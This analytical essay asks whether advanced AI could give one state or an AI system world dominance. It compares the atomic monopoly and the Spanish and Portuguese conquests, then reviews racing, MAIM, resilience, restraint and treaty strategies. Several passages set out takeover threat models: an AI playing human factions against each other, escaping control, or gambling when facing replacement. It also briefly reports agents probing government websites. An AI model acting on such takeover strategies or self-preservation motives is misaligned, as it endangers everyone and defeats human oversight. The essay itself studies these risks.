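James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. By late 1945 he had decided it wasn't helping and took up the idea of sharing control of it. Over the next few years Stalin tightened his control over Poland and Romania, and Czechoslovakia's communists seized power with his support. In June 1948 he blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain in response, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. An airlift supplied the city until Stalin gave up the blockade eleven months later.

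The atomic monopoly may have had some influence on Soviet behavior. Soviet forces left northern Iran in 1946, and they did not shoot down the transport aircraft flying to Berlin or march on Paris. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that American military leaders generally thought the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war. At most, the bomb discouraged Stalin from attacking. It did not make him give up territory he already held, which is much closer to what world domination would require.

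### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Air force generals, including LeMay and Carl Spaatz, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted the United States to threaten war to secure lasting peace. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on economic growth underlies Binder's estimates, also supported a preventive attack.

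Truman did not order a strike on the Soviet atomic program. Americans were tired of war, and their armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. A strike on a few laboratories would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet Union occupied much of Europe.

Overconfidence also helped keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years saw no need to hurry, and many even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, public support for preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended. A government that knew exactly how long its lead in AI would last might be more tempted to strike than Truman's was.

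### The Baruch Plan

The United States also considered giving the monopoly away. In March 1946 a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, proposed what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

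Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but reduced its role in mining and refining. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the final stage. The commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

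Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each government would punish its own violators. The United States would have disarmed first and trusted the Soviet Union to police itself. In December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was effectively a veto.

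Baruch had spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto, although his critics pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, regardless of the voting rules. The order of the stages was a much harder problem, because each step weakened one side before the other. Inspection was harder still, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned the locations of targets for American bombs.

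Stalin was probably unwilling to accept the plan in any case. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and that better diplomacy alone would not have saved it. They also warn against reading too much into a single case, and recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions.

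Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial enforcement. That may be true, but the failure of a plan that had to contend with Stalin is weak evidence for it. The problem of inspection is a better guide to AI because it did not depend on who led the Soviet Union. A government inspecting a rival's data centres could also learn where to attack them or how to copy what they contained.

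### Was it inability or restraint?

The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a country can have a weapon first without being able to rule with it. It is less useful for explaining why the United States did not try. The thirteen bombs it had in 1947 probably could not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender, so the case is weak evidence about whether the United States would have used a decisive advantage.

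The Korean War is a better test of restraint, and it shows that a large advantage in weapons can go unused for years. When China intervened in late 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none. American leaders considered using the bombs but did not, because they feared a wider war with the Soviet Union, which by then had a few of its own, and because the idea alarmed their allies. The war ended in 1953 close to where it had started.

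But the atomic analogy may mislead sceptics, because the bomb could only destroy. It could not find Soviet laboratories, train bomber crews, guard an occupied city or build more bombs. Advanced AI might help with all of these. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second-strike capability, whereas AI has no obvious plateau.

### Bostrom on why an AI might not hold back

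Bostrom argues that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a state would be. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of his chapter, explains that governments rarely gamble everything for a chance of gaining more. They also depend on coalitions, which can break up if members, like Davidson's hundred property owners, fear being the next victims. A nuclear attack in the 1940s would have killed millions, whereas a superintelligent system might disarm every other country without killing anyone.

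Whether it makes sense to gamble on war depends on how much the gambler has to lose. Suppose a state with 25% of the world's resources could fight a war that would leave it with either everything or nothing. If it valued every unit of resources equally, it should fight whenever its chance of winning was above 25%. If it valued resources by their square root, so that having four times as much was only twice as good, it would need a chance above 50%. An AI with 0.01% of the world's resources would need a chance above only 0.01% under the first rule and 1% under the second.

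An AI might therefore take the risk mainly because it had little to lose, rather than because it viewed risk differently from people. People with little to lose also take big risks. Cortés, for example, had defied the governor of Cuba and could expect severe punishment if he returned with nothing. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might be in a similar position, but one that expected to keep running might be more cautious.

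Bostrom's point about coalitions depends on the AI acting as a single agent. Copies of one model might cooperate perfectly, but they might also reach different conclusions from different information, and some might report the others to their developers.

The human toll of an attack matters most to the strategic argument, because a state that owned the AI would benefit from a bloodless method just as an independent AI would. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the atomic bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. That objection would not apply to a system that only switched off an enemy's missiles. Voters would have no massacre to oppose, though they might still object to ruling a foreign country afterwards.

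### Three conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world even if it started with very little of the world's power. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) presents three examples, with figures he summarised from Wikipedia, and he warns that he is not a historian.

Cortés arrived with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He marched to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Spaniards made up roughly 1%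 of the army that took Tenochtitlan.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A civil war had just ended, and the winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, captured him and gave orders to the Incas through him. After killing Atahualpa, the Spaniards ruled through puppet emperors, with help from thousands of warriors from peoples the Incas had conquered. One puppet, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he failed to retake the capital, Cuzco. Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

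Afonso de Albuquerque went to the Indian Ocean in 1506 to seize the ports through which its trade passed. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, often with local help.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the Spanish conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the invaders also succeeded because of strategic and diplomatic skill they had acquired from earlier conquests. An AI might likewise not need miraculous weapons if it could advise one human faction against another and gradually become the real ruler.

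Another explanation for the 500 warriors is that they would have come from a particular city, whose old enemies would have had good reason to distrust them. Cortés had no such history in Mexico, so rival cities could each hope to use him. An AI that offered its services to several competing governments might have the same advantage, even if it were no better at diplomacy than they were.

### How much was disease?

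In the comments on the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that European diseases, more than weapons or cunning, had destroyed the two American empires. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Incas within a few years, and said it had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war. He also pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas, and Europeans had no good protection against malaria until they had quinine.

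Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without an epidemic. He argued that even a 90% loss of population would have left the Spaniards outnumbered by perhaps 1,000 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. Barnett answered that such a loss weakens a society by more than the drop in numbers, because it also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to act together.

Barnett is right that headcounts miss this damage, but the timing in Mexico gives Kokotajlo some support. Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the capital. But the Aztecs had also beaten him by then, and he took the city only after the epidemic had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the city's defenders. Without smallpox, his early successes might not have led to conquest.

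Kokotajlo briefly added a caveat that such takeovers happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

### What historians credit instead

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish victory mainly to disease and divisions among native peoples. He accepts that steel swords gave the Spaniards an advantage, but thinks they had too few guns and horses for these to explain the result. He also rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men conquered millions. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting and supplied far more soldiers than Cortés did, so the fall of Tenochtitlan was as much a local war as a Spanish one.

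J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, extends the argument to other continents in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He denies that European armies of the period were generally superior. In Asia and Africa, Europeans mostly deferred to powerful land empires, and the Portuguese survived partly because those empires cared less about the sea. Albuquerque held ports and fortresses but could not have marched inland and overthrown the rulers of India.

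Much of the evidence also comes from the winners. Cortés described his campaign in letters to the king of Spain, from whom he needed a pardon. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, observes that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed native people as childlike. A story in which Cortés outwitted everyone suited both Cortés and these writers. Kokotajlo accepts that another part of the legend is false, since most Aztecs probably never took the Spaniards for gods.

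Restall and Sharman weaken the argument that technology explains the conquests more than they weaken Kokotajlo's, since he already thought the invaders' weapons were only moderately better. But their work leaves him to explain why the Spaniards, who supplied about 1% of the army, ended up ruling. Disease kept killing their local allies, ships brought more Spaniards, and no local power united the others against them. A government that thought it was using an AI against its rivals might make the Tlaxcalans' mistake, but only if the AI kept growing stronger after the war while its human partners did not.

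### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only favourable cases. He argues that three such successes from one corner of Europe in one generation could hardly be luck, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. But quite a few of their expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539, found no empire to seize, and died there along with about half of his force.

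In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Portuguese also suffered defeats. In 1510 Khoikhoi herders near the Cape of Good Hope killed Francisco de Almeida, Albuquerque's predecessor, and more than fifty of his men. Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders.

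Suppose twenty expeditions each had a 10% chance of conquering an empire. The chance that at least two would succeed is about 61%, and later writers would probably remember those two. So we can't tell from Cortés and Pizarro alone whether such an expedition had a 10% or a 90% chance of success. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo's main claim, which is only that small forces can *occasionally* conquer large ones. A 10% chance of an AI doing the same would be alarming, but we can't tell from his examples whether the chance is 10%, 1%, or much smaller.

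The failed conquests also suggest what the successful ones had in common. Cortés and Pizarro each found a large, centralised empire with resentful subjects and an emperor they could capture. The Mapuche had no emperor, so killing or capturing one leader did not defeat the rest.

### The cases side by side

| | Atomic monopoly | Cortés and Pizarro | Albuquerque | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
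| Breadth of the technology | One kind of weapon | Steel, horses, guns and ships | Mainly ships and cannons | Potentially every field |
| Size and length of the lead | Total for 49 months, but with few usable bombs | Thousands of years in ironworking | Modest | Months at present |
| Ease of copying | Hard, even with spies | Steel was hard to make, but horses could change hands | Opponents already had cannons | Often easy so far |
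| Victim's ability to retaliate | The Red Army could overrun Western Europe | None against Spain itself | None against Portugal, but forts were vulnerable | Nuclear weapons, for some states |
| Dependence on allies | Needed overseas bases | About 99% of the army at Tenochtitlan | Often essential | Chips, power and other supplies |

No past case matches AI in every respect. The atomic monopoly resembles a contest between today's great powers more closely than the Spanish conquests do, because the Soviet Union knew about the bomb, had time to copy it and could do terrible harm if attacked. The case counts against the assumption that a country with a new weapon can quickly turn a head start into dominance, but it does not show that a longer lead in a broader technology would fail to produce dominance.

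The conquests resemble a takeover by an AI that had escaped human control more than a conquest by a state that led in AI. Like Cortés, the AI might start with few resources and depend on people who thought they were using it. And just as the Aztecs could not strike Spain, a government might be unable to destroy every copy of the AI. A leading state would be much easier to hit, because its rivals would know where its cities were. The conquests are therefore weak evidence that such a state could overpower China or Russia, which have nuclear weapons and would know far more about their opponent than Moctezuma knew about Spain.

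People can also choose whichever of the two precedents suits their argument. A fair survey would include less dramatic leads. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made all others obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world. Germany launched its first equivalent two years later.

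## What states are advised to do

Writers who take seriously the danger that the first holder of advanced AI may dominate everyone else have recommended five strategies. A government could try to be first, threaten to wreck any rival project that gets close, protect itself against whatever a rival builds, promise not to abuse a lead of its own, or seek an agreement that nobody will build such a system.

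*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they predict. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first developer of superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally rapid progress but think humanity will lose control. According to the "replacement doctrine", AI will do much of the work people do now without overturning the balance of power.

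These forecasts narrow the choice of policy but don't settle it. People who hold the replacement doctrine don't think there is a point at which a state wins the AI race, so they have more reason to follow Ding's advice and spread AI through the economy. People who are sure that superintelligence would escape control have no reason to build it. The hardest disagreements are among people who think dominance is possible but aren't sure that superintelligence could be controlled.

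RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated what would happen if China, rather than an American company, reached AGI first. Some possible responses would have helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously participants considered these responses depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would bring. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended action against China's AI progress.

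### Racing to be first

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well before China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than most officials by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Aschenbrenner thinks that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up some of it for safety, for example by pausing during an intelligence explosion to work on controlling its AI. Once an American victory was certain, he would have Washington offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would leave their governments alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on who could build it. In 2024, Dario Amodei expressed a similar hope that democracies might turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991".

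*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this advice: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while rivals do not brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. This is a reasonable argument against stopping too early, but it doesn't justify hurrying once the systems exist.

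Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead long enough that a country can use part of it for safety work and still be ahead. Today's leads are a matter of months, and a country that is four months ahead and uses three of them for safety work has one month left. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States finished. For the plan to succeed, China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

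### A greater prize gives rivals more reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If they hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could neutralise their nuclear deterrents, and would have good reason to stop it before it succeeded.

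A rival has more reason to attack American data centres the more harm it expects from American dominance, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack would harm the rival by 20 units, mostly through retaliation, and would halve the American project's chance of success. If the rival thinks American dominance would harm it by 30 units, the attack can prevent at most 15 units of expected harm and is not worthwhile. If it thinks dominance would harm it by 100 units, the attack is worthwhile whenever the project would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of success. The example supports Mueller's advice that the leading country should not exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces.

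Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race might avoid this danger. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would need a lot of power, chips and staff, which spies could monitor. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Stealing American research lets rivals keep up, so better security could also backfire by giving them more reason to attack.

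This is a strong argument against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker if governments are unsure, because they may prefer to wait. If Fearon is right that nuclear states could preserve their ability to retaliate, superintelligence would also give less of an advantage than the states racing to build it think, and rivals would have less reason to go to war over it.

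Rendall and colleagues list several other reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and a strike on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looked harmless. Past cases partly support these doubts. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let it continue. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

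But the United States also risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also increase the danger of war over Taiwan and its chip factories, even if neither side attacked an AI project.

### A race that nobody wins

The winner might also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that loss of control is most likely and most harmful under the conditions that advocates of racing assume. An AI that could defeat the strongest armed forces would be a catastrophe if it escaped. To get so far ahead of every rival's AI, it would probably have to improve extremely quickly, leaving its developers little time to adapt their safeguards. Competition would also tempt them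 to move people and computers from safety research to making the AI more capable.

A government might knowingly accept this danger. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence that it builds. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will build the superintelligence, because a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% risk. It will also be taking that 10% risk with the lives of people in every other country.

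Scientists have held themselves to stricter standards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

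### Threatening to sabotage a monopoly

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They think rivals would attack a project that aimed at dominance, and they want to use that threat to keep the peace. They call their doctrine "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, a state would not make an aggressive bid for a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project.

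The attacks could begin with espionage and then escalate. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. If that failed, rivals could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, and might then fire missiles at the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burying data centres would prevent this. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

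*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the great powers, but that governments should make it safer. It advises each side to explain in advance what it would do and when. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, and rivals should be able to inspect enough of them to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. MAIM is one part of a wider plan, which would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and expand domestic chip production.

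MAIM does not need a treaty, and it gives even a country that expects to win the race a reason to hold back. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it and knows what would trigger it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr returns to a critique he published earlier with two RAND colleagues, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

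False alarms would make this worse. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was close and 10% of the time if it was not. Only about 16% of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after each alarm would usually attack a project that was not close to superintelligence.

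David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that MAIM would need changes before it could work as a deterrent. An intelligence explosion might happen too fast for rivals to notice and stop it, so they would have to agree on an earlier limit. That would make the doctrine safer, but also much more like the treaties it was meant to avoid.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missile strikes unnecessary, and governments would need less certainty to ruin a training run than to bomb a building. They also note that training is unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass as an ordinary fault. This helps the saboteur avoid retaliation, but it doesn't deter a developer that mistakes the attack for a bug, because the developer will fix the bug and continue training.

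Mazarr also thinks MAIM's analogy to the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side would constantly be deciding whether to strike first.

### Preparing to withstand the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These measures are meant to give an enemy less to gain from attacking and to keep more options open for American leaders however AI develops, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

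In Mazarr's own version, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. RAND has also argued that a country that manages AI risks well could gain an advantage over its rivals if damaging incidents became more common.

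Much of this would be worth doing under any of the three doctrines. A hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker is a foreign state, a criminal or an AI that has escaped control. But resilience as a defence against domination depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would allow one country to subjugate the rest. If one developer instead made years of progress in a few months, measures such as spare generators and better passwords would not protect its rivals for long.

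Making an AI industry more resilient can also frighten rivals. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American industry. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun. Hiding data centres would also undermine the transparency that Mazarr wants to offer China. The United States could avoid some of these problems by starting with measures that protect its AI without concealing it, such as backup power supplies and better defences against hackers.

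### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals while keeping its lead. It would commit not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made doing so easy. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

The difficulty is making the promise believable. One method is a costly signal, an action that a government would be unlikely to take if it were insincere. For example, a president might stake the country's reputation on a public pledge. But a government that secretly wanted dominance could make the same pledge, keep it until nobody could resist, and then break it. To prevent this, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh the value of world domination. American voters might not punish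 a president for deceiving an adversary, and countries that had just lost their independence would have no means of imposing a penalty.

The government could also change. China might trust one president completely and still worry about the next. Even the same president might become more aggressive once dominance was within reach.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible to break the promise. Their more practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Their speculative ones include "active shields", Drexler's term for automatic defences. A shield that protected every country and that no government could switch off would be far more convincing than a promise made in a speech, but nobody knows how to build one.

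Restraint looks more practical if rivals are uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if it were, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. Multiplied together, these give a 6% risk. If China would go to war over any risk above 5%, an American promise of restraint only has to lower the 40% to 33%. The United States would not have to convince China completely, but it would have to start before China became sure that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it.

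The promise would also have to cover private companies, because the Chinese government might see a model as an American government weapon even if the US government regarded it as a company's product. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power.

### Building it together, later or not at all

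An international agreement could prevent anyone from winning the race to build advanced AI, rather than protect people from the winner. Some writers want one international project to do all the most advanced research, a role similar to that of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international agency to oversee the most powerful systems. Others want a delay. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called the same year for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it.

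These proposals carry different risks. A joint project would end the race only if every capable country joined, and whoever ran it might gain the power that members didn't want one another to have. A pause is simpler, but it could favour the developer that cheated or used the time best. A ban would have to last much longer, and Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers.

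Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the dangerous capabilities meant to trigger it. Without inspection, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and not closely tied to the rest of the economy. That seems optimistic, since the same chips can be used to run a chatbot and to train its successor.

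Whether a country would want to cheat depends on how much it would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, but both score higher if they both hold back than if they both race.

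But these payoffs assume that winning is safe. Suppose that any race carries a 30% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 points, less than the 3 points for holding back together, but racing is still better if the other country races. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, two countries get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

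*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result in a different way. In its simplest model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. The conditions for cooperation improve only when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

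How much better cooperation is depends on how bad it would be to lose control. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country, losing it is worth 0, cooperation is worth 0.5, and losing control of AI is worth −C. The risk of losing control is 20% if the countries race and 5% if they cooperate. If *p* is the country's chance of winning a race in which AI stays under control, racing is worth

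0.8p − 0.2C

and cooperating is worth

0.475 − 0.05C

The table shows how small C has to be for racing to be the better choice.

| Chance of winning | Racing is better if C is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | never, for any C of zero or more |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 2.2 |

C is 1 when the gap between losing control and defeat is as large as the gap between defeat and victory. A country with a 70% chance of winning should race only if it thinks losing control wouldn't be much worse than losing to its rival. Even a country certain to win should cooperate if C is above about 2.2. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would choose a much higher value for C.

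The result depends heavily on the assumption that cooperation is safer. If racing and cooperating carried the same risk of losing control, racing would be better whenever the chance of winning was above 50%. The model also leaves out the danger that a race would start a war. Including that danger would favour cooperation. The model also assumes that an agreement would divide the benefits equally.

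Its most serious omission is the possibility that the rival breaks the agreement. Suppose that a rival who cheats always wins if AI stays under control, and that cheating raises the risk of losing control back to 20%. If the odds of winning an open race are even and C is 1, cooperation is better only if the chance of cheating is below 36%. If C is 10, cooperation is better as long as that chance is below about 80%. Fear of losing control can therefore justify an imperfect agreement, but a government that considers the danger small will insist on much stricter inspection, which was also a problem for the Baruch Plan.

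Governments could cooperate on safety without agreeing to stop developing advanced AI. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. Rendall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about these devices with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Sharing AI safety research could be harder, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

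### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States often talks as if it is racing, but its policies have been less consistent. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is meant to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers with government research data so that scientists can use AI to make discoveries faster. That is closer to spreading AI through American science than to the crash programme for AGI that the commission recommended.

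The administration has also loosened chip export controls, and in December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to sell a rival the means to catch up if it believed that a lead of a few months would decide who ruled the world.

In September 2026 some of the developers asked for a slower race. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and then seeking cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole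 industry did not need to slow down. In August he had written that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might catch a company breaking its own safety rules, but they could not stop a company that follows its rules from racing.

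Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, and the two governments planned another exchange by November. A reliable channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful under almost any of the policies described here, but it would not let either side check what the other was building.

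### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest a race either. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race. Some of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China weakens regulation.

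According to most accounts of official Chinese thinking, Mazarr reports, Chinese experts generally expect gradual competition, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. China's AI Plus plan fits this view. But some Chinese companies have higher ambitions. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

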